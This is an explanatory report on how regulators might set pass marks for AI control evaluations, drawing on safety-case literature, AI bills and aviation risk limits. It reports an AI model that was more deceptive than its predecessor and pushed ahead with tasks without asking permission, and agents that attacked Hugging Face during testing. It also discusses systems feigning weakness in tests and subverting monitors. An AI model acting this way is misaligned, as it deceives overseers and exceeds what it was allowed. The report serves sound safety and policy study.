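# Pass-fail thresholds for AI control evaluations in regulatory approval

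## What is a control evaluation, and what would it mean to pass one?

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI system. Its designers assume the worst about the system's aims, and a red team (the people or systems that play the attacker) makes the system try to defeat its safeguards. They are looking for subversion, which is when an AI system deliberately defeats its safeguards and causes an outcome they exist to prevent. A developer can run such a test for its own information. A regulator could make approval depend on the result, and would then need a pass mark, the result a system must reach before its developer may deploy it.

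On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an outline for AI legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it includes independent safety testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide how safe a model must be to meet those thresholds.

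### Deploying a system without trusting it

The natural way to show that a system is safe is to show that it has good aims, but this is hard because evidence about aims comes from watching behaviour, and a system that can tell a test from real use might behave well in the test for bad reasons. Saying that a system has "aims" here means that it plans and that its reasoning loosely resembles human thought, and does not imply that it is conscious.

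In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of how a developer might argue for deploying a model much more capable than those available at the time. In these sketches, the developer cannot rule out that the model is able to cause a catastrophe, feign weakness in capability tests, or undermine monitoring. The developer may well have grounds for thinking the model harmless, but the model might be able to sabotage the tests that would ordinarily settle the matter.

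*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This is true only if a deceptive system is more likely than an honest one to pass the behavioural test, perhaps because the honest one makes clumsy mistakes. If both would pass almost every time, a pass does not help to tell them apart. In both cases, a pass gives little reassurance that the system is honest.

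Tests also miss failures for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, showed failures the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company then paused access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concedes that, for models still in the research phase, it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment here means training a model to act as its developers intend.

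One response is to keep such systems switched off. This would also rule out systems that would have done years of harmless work, because the doubt applies to every system above a certain level of ability. Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. One can reject his case entirely. But anyone who thinks deployment might sometimes be justified has reason to ask a narrower question: if the system did have bad aims, could it act on them successfully?

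### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument, one of which is built on that question, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber could not steal the diamond in any circumstances, for example because he is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, he could steal it if he were free, but he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he is able to steal it but will not, because he is firmly committed to obeying the law. A deference argument is like hiring a security service and taking the manager's word that the diamond is safe. For AI, the manager is a credible AI adviser that vouches for other systems.

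*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) predicts that developers will rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference. Inability arguments stop working early, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar division. Developers of the systems of that time could argue from lack of capability, but for significantly more dangerous systems they would have to argue that the safeguards are effective or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm.

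In practice, these kinds of argument overlap. A control argument usually assumes that some component of the arrangement is reliable, which requires a separate trustworthiness argument for that component. It also assumes that nobody can steal the model, because a thief could run it without the safeguards.

### What the test measures

Developers first list the outcomes they will not accept and describe the setting in which the system will work. They identify the parts of that setting they do not trust and assume those parts will follow their best available strategy for causing an unacceptable outcome. A red team lists strategies and tries them, using harmless stand-ins where a real attempt would be dangerous. Each complete attempt is called a campaign, and the attack success rate is the share of campaigns in which the red team achieves the unacceptable outcome before anything stops it.

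A control evaluation must also measure usefulness, which is how much of the system's legitimate work still gets done with the safeguards in place. Otherwise, a safeguard could pass by blocking everything, since its attack success rate would be zero.

The attack success rate estimates how often subversion works when a determined adversary attempts it, not how often the system would attempt it. The method assumes the worst about the system's aims, so the score overstates the risk of subversion if the system is in fact well-intentioned. But the score may be too low if the system is more ingenious than the red team, because it could find a route that the red team missed.

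How serious this is depends on how capable the system is. Clymer and colleagues think red teams can keep up with moderately capable systems, because they have private knowledge of the countermeasures, can revise and retry attacks, and can use AI assistance. They are much less sure about systems whose work humans cannot reliably evaluate, which might also devise evasion plans that no red team had considered. They still see some hope, because such a system might not be able to use much of its computing power for planning.

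### Two successes in a hundred

In a hypothetical evaluation, a red team runs 100 campaigns against a system and achieves the prohibited outcome in 2, while the system retains 85% of its useful work. Should a regulator approve the system?

This result is not enough to decide whether the system should pass, because it leaves out how severe the prohibited outcome is. If the outcome is the loss of an afternoon's work, 2% looks tolerable, and a regulator might reasonably ask whether the safeguards are worth a 15% loss of output. Hardly anyone would accept 2% if the outcome were thousands of deaths. The result also leaves out the period of use. A two-week trial gives fewer occasions for subversion than five years of continuous use, and converting a rate per campaign into a probability per year requires assumptions about how often attempts occur.

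Even once both of these are fixed, someone must still set the limit. The 100 campaigns don't show whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a given harm is acceptable. That is a judgement about what risks people should have to bear, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider regulators the most legitimate actors to make it.

The average may also hide the success rate of the most effective strategy, which is the figure that matters most. Suppose the red team made ten attempts at each of ten strategies, and both successes came from the same one. That strategy worked in 2 attempts out of 10, and an adversary who knew this would use only that strategy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that safety evidence in general should bound the worst case, and counts reporting only mean performance under attack as a weakness in a study.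 Ten attempts are too few to establish that the true rate is 20%, but a regulator that defined its pass mark as an average over all campaigns would miss the problem.

A policy can include a test without saying what score counts as a pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which describes a possible test in which red-teamers play a hostile AI agent and the safeguards must detect harmful behaviour with "a high recall rate", meaning that they catch a large share of it. The reviewers wanted the developer to describe what evidence would be sufficient. A high rate could be 90% or 99.99%, and for a severe harm, a regulator would mainly want to know whether the safeguards miss one attempt in ten or one in ten thousand.

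### Kinds of threshold

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold in AI regulation. One is a compute threshold, which limits the number of computing operations used to train a model. Regulators can measure training compute easily and early, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act uses it this way. The Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk and puts extra duties on their providers.

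A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which further safeguards are required. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A risk threshold specifies how small the risk must be by limiting the estimated likelihood of a harm of stated severity. Regulators in other industries often set several such limits, each pairing a likelihood with a severity. A pass mark differs from both kinds of threshold because it is a limit on a test result.

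| Limit | Stated in terms of | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Does this model need a closer look? | 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Does this model need further safeguards? | "High" capability in OpenAI's framework |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | How much risk may remain? | Under 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the deployment, an illustrative figure from Clymer and colleagues |
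| Pass mark | Result of a test | Did this system, with these safeguards, do well enough? | At most 1 success in 100 campaigns (invented) |

The term "risk threshold" has no single meaning. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used it for what were really capability thresholds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to both qualitative and quantitative limits.

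In principle, a risk threshold is the best guide to whether a system needs more safeguards because it concerns the harm itself, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, work backwards through a model of how harm would come about to find the capabilities that would breach them, and then rely mainly on thresholds for those capabilities. A regulator could derive a pass mark in the same way. It could also choose one directly, for example by basing it on what the best existing safeguards achieve, but then nobody would know how much risk a passing system carries.

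### The threshold inside a safety case

A test result reaches a regulator as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

In the version that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI, the developer argues that the chance of its systems causing a catastrophe during a "deployment window" is below an acceptable limit, for example 0.1%. The developer also specifies how large a catastrophe it means, for example billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This argument includes the limit, severity and period that were missing from the invented test result. Clymer and colleagues add that the acceptable probability should fall as the severity rises, and that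 extending the window should require a new assessment.

To support the overall claim, the developer breaks "no catastrophe" down into specific outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then argues that the parts of the arrangement are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, either individually or in combination. It may assign a probability to each step and combine these into a single estimate.

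When a control evaluation is the main evidence, the argument must show that the estimated risk is below the limit and that the estimate is not too low. The second claim needs a different kind of evidence. For the system with 2 successes in 100 campaigns, a calculation from the score and the planned use might show that the estimated risk is acceptable. That calculation could not be relied on if a better red team would have succeeded 10 times, or if the real setting offers opportunities for attack that the test setting lacked.

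Developers can respond by showing that the red team is as capable as the system, and by leaving a safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing for this margin with easier versions of a dangerous task. If the system can do only the easier versions, a modest error in the evaluation is less likely to matter.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without its most important feature, attention to safety throughout development. They argue that a plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions as they developed it, and that tests are only one part of the case for it. AI safety cases tend to start at deployment and to rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document is only a formality for approving a decision.

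This is a strong objection to any regulator that would approve a system just for passing the control evaluation. It has less force if the evaluation is one of several pieces of evidence, and Clymer and colleagues do ask for continuous monitoring after deployment, with approval revoked if the case no longer holds. They also want outside experts to submit a "risk case" against the system. Feakins and colleagues are unimpressed by the risk case proposal, which they say the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected.

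Developers do not claim to have met the standard of older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover one stage of training and not deployment.

Setting a numerical threshold has proved harder than outlining the safety argument around it. Anthropic held in 2024 that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it declined to specify "a target risk threshold" in its sketches of safety cases because the right figure would depend on information it did not yet have. It also gave no probability bounds, because different lines of research could leave very different degrees of confidence in each step. Anthropic judged that none of the sketches fully addressed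 the risk of sabotage.

That was a defensible choice for a preliminary document that committed the company to nothing. A regulator deciding on an application is in a different position, because approving the system means accepting some level of risk, whether or not anyone has stated it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's more recent view that the risks of AI can never fall "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small". A regulator would have to put a figure on "very small" before it could derive a pass mark from that view.

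## Do current laws and company policies say how much loss-of-control risk is acceptable?

Laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) put figures on how severe a harm must be before developers have special duties to prevent it. Lawmakers and companies mostly use words such as "material", "adequate" and "acceptable", rather than figures, to limit how likely that harm may be. They treat loss of control the same way as weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and subversion is one way it could happen.

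### Severity in figures, likelihood in words

The usual threshold for severe harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a close variant. The "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" it covers include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property loss, in a single incident.

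Suppose one system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. Both accidents exceed the severity threshold. "Material" presumably includes the first risk and excludes the second, but the definition doesn't settle whether it includes a risk in between, such as 1 in 10,000. "Foreseeable" is little help, because people can foresee very unlikely events. The severity threshold also produces odd results, since a model that would almost certainly kill 40 people would not count as a catastrophic risk under this definition, though other laws would apply to it.

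Loose wording matters less in a law that is mainly about disclosure, such as California's SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written before the bill passed, lists its main duties: developers must publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments in confidence and protect whistleblowers. A developer can do all of this without any agreement on how much risk is too much. It sets its own limit, and the public learns something about how the developer applied it.

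OpenAI's framework, published on 28 May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, contains no maximum probability of catastrophe (OpenAI, 2026). Developers can follow the Code to comply with the AI Act. The omission is good evidence that neither SB 53 nor the Code requires such a maximum, since a document written to satisfy both ought to include one if either did. It is not proof, because OpenAI could have misread its duties, and for EU purposes the published framework is only a summary of a fuller document.

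There is less evidence for other states. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 alongside SB 53 and urges states to converge around their "common safeguards". This suggests that the three laws have a similar design, but laws with similar duties could still define an unacceptable risk differently.

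By 9 September 2026, California's legislature had passed SB 813 and sent it to the governor. Lehane describes the bill as setting up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. His summary mentions no risk limit for those organisations to apply. Assessors need some limit to certify a model as safe enough, so if the law sets none, they in effect choose it themselves.

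### How OpenAI decides that a risk is acceptable

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three categories of risk, including loss of control. It also defines three tiers of capability. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow situations after heavy prompting by testers. In the middle tier, a model works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. In the top tier, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

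To find out whether a model has reached a new tier, the company runs tests with performance thresholds set in advance. It also considers other evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts. The final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This decision is about capability, so a model could enter a higher tier and still be safe enough to deploy, given strong safeguards.

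OpenAI then considers how large and how probable the harm is, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It deploys the model only if the risk that remains after safeguards is within "acceptable levels". If the risk is higher, the company must first add measures that "sufficiently minimize" it. The framework has no figure for an acceptable level in any category, so readers cannot tell what OpenAI compares its probability estimates with.

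Nobody can measure a safety margin between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit until someone has stated that limit. OpenAI says it leaves a safety margin, and gives the example of treating models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. That is a sensible precaution, but the margin in this example is between what a model has been shown to do and what it might be able to do.

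OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI systems that improve themselves, and warns that they may change substantially. A company that has not decided which capabilities matter would have trouble assigning a probability of harm to each.

Companies can reasonably defend using capability tiers on the grounds that risk estimates are unreliable. But Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving such tiers from a limit on risk, and OpenAI's framework does not show that the company did this for loss of control. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had followed its own process, but would struggle to argue that it had accepted too much risk by its own standard.

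In the previous section's example, a red team succeeded against the system in 2 of 100 campaigns. Under OpenAI's framework, this result would be relevant to whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the framework doesn't specify how many successes are acceptable. Reviewers might well approve the system at 2 successes and reject it at 20, and they could defend either decision at 8.

Under the framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. These conditions would be a natural place for a numerical threshold, such as a maximum rate at which a later red team defeats the safeguards. The threshold would not settle how much risk is tolerable in general, but it would commit the company in advance to reopening its decision if the rate were exceeded.

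### Models that never leave the company

A model can escape control before its developer releases it, so rules that begin at release would come too late. During testing in July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

SB 53 requires developers to address the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight. OpenAI's framework has a similar but narrow provision, which applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. On OpenAI's reading of its obligations, a model that only its own staff use does not automatically get the full assessment.

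Since the July incident, OpenAI has described stricter internal practices. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce a safety case, meaning structured safety documentation, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Managers in charge of the training would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

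A veto can partly substitute for a threshold. If each reviewer has a private sense of how much risk is too much, the run goes ahead only when the most cautious of them is satisfied. How strict this is depends on who the reviewers are and whether they feel free to object, so it can change when one of them leaves.

The Indian Express reports that the September guidelines call on developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set "specific blocking thresholds", but the article gives no values. Such thresholds would protect the validity of the tests but would not define what result is good enough.

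In November OpenAI described reviews at three stages: research, internal use and external release. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and reviewers judge at each stage whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. As with the framework in May, the standard is qualitative, and the procedure is meant to ensure that responsible people apply it.

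OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. So a company can reject a model without a numerical limit on risk. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release, since customers do not want an assistant that misreports what it has done. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that carried a small chance of catastrophe.

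### Waiting until the danger is imminent

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal law, the AEGIS Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays the report, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the California figures. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

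Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

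The word "imminent" narrows the test a great deal, because risk can add up over years without a catastrophe ever being close at hand. If a model has a steady 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over ten years of use is nearly 10%, which few people would accept. Yet the chance on any given day is about 1 in 36,000, so an official who had to show that a catastrophe was imminent could never do so.

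Control evaluations are particularly ill-suited to this test because they provide no evidence that an AI system will soon try to defeat its safeguards. Even if a red team defeated the safeguards in half of its campaigns, the developer could still tell the judge that nothing suggested the system would try.

Anthropic has reasons to want a high bar. CNA notes that in June the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. After that, it might well prefer a judge, a list of dangers and a single responsible department. Imminence is also a familiar and defensible test for an emergency power used against a model that people already depend on. It would be a poor test for approving a new model, because a regulator would have to approve models whose dangers were serious but not yet imminent.

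Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft mirrors language in California laws, including SB 53. This is fair evidence that Anthropic did not invent convenient figures, but weaker evidence that the figures are low enough. California uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government may step in. A 50-death threshold is fairly demanding if it makes a company report on a possible 50 deaths, but lenient if it stops the government from acting on a likely 40.

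Business Today adds that none of the recent incidents with AI agents caused casualties or damage on this scale. They would therefore count under the draft only as evidence that something much worse was about to happen.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done. CNA reports that he also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

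The advocacy group Fathom (2026) raised a similar objection to the FRONTIER Act about timing. It welcomed the bill in July but asked for powers to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### From emergency powers to licences

Fathom summarises the FRONTIER Act's general standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". This suits a control evaluation much better than imminence does, because the evaluation measures mitigation. Licensed private organisations would verify that developers met the standard, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

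Revocation is a good discipline for frequent failures, but it may come too late for rare catastrophes. Suppose a lax verifier approves ten models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. On average, a century would pass before the first one, and until then the verifier's record would look as clean as that of a much stricter rival. If developers can choose between the two, many will prefer the lax one. Regulators could detect the problem sooner by repeating the verifier's tests, but they would then have to decide for themselves what "adequate" means.

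Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties tiered by developer size, including audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December.

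By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

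Under an emergency power, the government has to show that a model is dangerous, so inconclusive evidence favours deployment. A licensing law favours delay in the same situation, because the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. Evidence about loss of control is likely to stay inconclusive for years, so the choice between these two kinds of law could matter more than the exact wording of the standard. Licensing also makes a pass mark harder to avoid, because the regulator must approve or reject every application. It may still decide case by case, but developers will then try to infer the mark from its past decisions.

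An older Senate bill comes closest to addressing probability. In 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test all systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the tests would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and scheming. Developers would have to comply with the programme before deploying a system, which is different from having to do well in the tests, and the article mentions no likelihood that would rule a model out.

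| Proposal | Condition for stopping a model | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Model is dangerous; general standard is "adequate mitigation" (July version) | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | No approval, no release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Model is dangerous | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the severity figures, and a court order | Private draft |
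| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Developer does not comply with the testing programme | Proposed in 2025 |

Other proposals would restrict AI more bluntly. A House "kill switch" bill, reported in July, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", in Casar's words, quoted by Common Dreams. A ban avoids setting a tolerable level of risk for the systems it covers. Someone would still have to decide which systems it covers, and whether humans can control a given system remains uncertain.

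### Limits that move with the safeguards

Amodei's outline of 30 November goes beyond the October draft. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. They would no longer have to show that disaster is imminent. But the limit is relative, so if capabilities and safeguards improve together, the remaining risk could fall, stay the same or rise, depending on what counts as a matching improvement.

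The outline also differs on the role of the states. The October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Amodei asked for federal minimum requirements that states could exceed, so California could demand a lower attack success rate than the national pass mark. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, so a company that had passed every required test could still lose in court.

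OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes a moving limit, under which developers would demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how easily people can monitor the model. OpenAI accepts that applying such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

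### Should the number be in the law?

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues against writing detailed rules into statute because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law can. He is right about testing methods, since a law that prescribed today's control evaluation could be out of date within a year. But there is no obvious reason for the tolerable risk of 50 deaths to change with each new model. Congress could set that risk level, or instruct a regulator to set it, and leave the choice of tests open.

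A better objection is that nobody can yet show that a model meets a numerical limit, so putting one in law might encourage developers to produce unfounded estimates that fall just below it. That danger is a reason to state how uncertain an estimate is and to leave a margin. It is a weaker reason for stating no limit, because others can at least object to a published figure.

Executives offer probabilities in public. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites Amodei's earlier estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That is a guess about everything that might go wrong, so a regulator could not turn it into a limit for one deployment. Still, it weakens the argument that the subject is too uncertain for any numbers.

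Congress may not vote on these questions soon. Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Donald Trump, who could veto them, has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary.

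Under that accord, internal and external auditors are to assess safety. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. These auditors and standard-setters will probably have to judge whether a model is safe enough before Congress has defined "safe enough".

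## What risk do aviation regulators accept, and where does the figure come from?

US aviation law also states its limit on risk in words, requiring manufacturers of airliners to make any catastrophic failure "extremely improbable". Unlike the drafters of the AI laws, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has defined its phrase and attached a figure to it. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure as extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. For manufacturers who calculate the probability, this means about one in a billion per flight hour.

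Koessler and colleagues cite this figure as an example of a risk threshold, but the binding rule states the limit only in words. The figure is in the guidance, which describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others.

### The worse the effect, the rarer it must be

A manufacturer first works out what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft. The FAA calls each possibility a failure condition and sorts these conditions into five classes by severity. The class determines how rare the condition must be.

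| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Overburdened crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
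| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

From "minor" upwards, each class has a limit 100 times stricter than the one before. The limits are approximate because data on how often components fail are imprecise. For the two worst classes, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit, so a calculated three in a billion could pass where the limit is one in a billion.

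Besides limiting the probability of a catastrophic failure condition, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause one. If losing one part would bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer cannot win approval by calculating that the part fails once in a trillion hours. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that nuclear power, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations also combine fixed requirements with probabilities.

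This approach depends on classifying each failure's severity correctly. If a manufacturer underestimates the severity, the failure faces a looser limit and lighter scrutiny, which was part of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### From Concorde to one in a billion

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were deciding how safe the supersonic airliner Concorde had to be. According to the FAA, they took the rate of severe accidents from all causes to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that about 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems, rather than causes such as weather or pilot error. This gave them a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures combined.

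The Concorde standard went no further. It capped the total and set no figure for individual catastrophic failures. But adding up every hazard on an aircraft turned out to be onerous, so the regulators simplified the task. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

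The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the figure ever since. The main aim was to ensure that adding more safety-critical systems to aircraft would not make catastrophic accidents more likely.

The regulators started from roughly how often aircraft were crashing and divided up the part of that risk that designers could control. Nobody worked out how much risk passengers ought to bear. One defence is that people were already choosing to fly at that level of risk. But few of them would have known the accident rate, and people may put up with a risk they don't consider acceptable because they need to travel.

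The assumed number of conditions, 100, is also only a convenient round number. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at the limit, would reach three times the original total.

Even with exactly 100 catastrophic failure conditions, the total risk can be uncomfortably high. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours in all. One condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, which roughly fits the idea that nobody expects it to happen. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine.

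The FAA does not treat these figures as goals for the accident rate, and it warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It has kept the figures because aircraft designed under the whole approach, including the ban on single failures and the use of engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. That record, built over decades of flying, is a better reason to trust the figure than its derivation, in which two of the three numbers were rough guesses.

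### Software has no failure rate

The one-in-a-billion limit is for failures that engineers can treat statistically. Pumps wear out and wires break, and manufacturers can use tests and experience to estimate how often. Software doesn't wear out, but a program that contains a mistake will do the wrong thing whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. A backup computer running the same program doesn't help, because it will fail in the same way at the same moment.

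The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. In a simple system, engineers can find errors by testing everything the system can do. Complex systems have too many possible states for this, so manufacturers may rely on "development assurance", planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. The worse the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous this work must be.

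For software, the FAA refers manufacturers to DO-178C, the current version of an industry standard. Its five levels of rigour correspond to the five severity classes, from Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition to Level E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has no probability assigned to it, so an engineer can show that a flight computer's hardware meets the numerical limit without quantifying errors in its code.

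The FAA takes a similar approach to human error. It does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew member making an error. If safety depends on a pilot responding to a warning, the manufacturer must instead verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Developers who rely on human reviewers to catch subversion could run the same kind of check on their reviewers.

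An AI model is software, so it does not fail through random wear, and a failure rate borrowed from mechanical parts would make no sense. Development assurance does not work well for it either, because that method relies on programmers writing down what the software must do and then showing that the code does it. Developers of an AI model instead fit billions of numbers to data and, as Touzet and colleagues point out, have no complete blueprint of the resulting logic. Touzet and colleagues want more research into verifiable AI designs, because only these could support the firm guarantees other industries demand for the worst outcomes.

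Control evaluations partly avoid this problem because some of the safeguards they test are ordinary software, which developers could build to aviation standards. If the safeguards include another AI model, that model has the same problem as the first.

### A limit for each launch

The FAA also regulates commercial space launches, and its rules for those launches do themselves set a numerical limit on risk to the public. All launch licensing has been under a single set of rules since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). These rules set a limit for each launch, because a limit per flight hour would be of little use for a rocket whose flight lasts only minutes.

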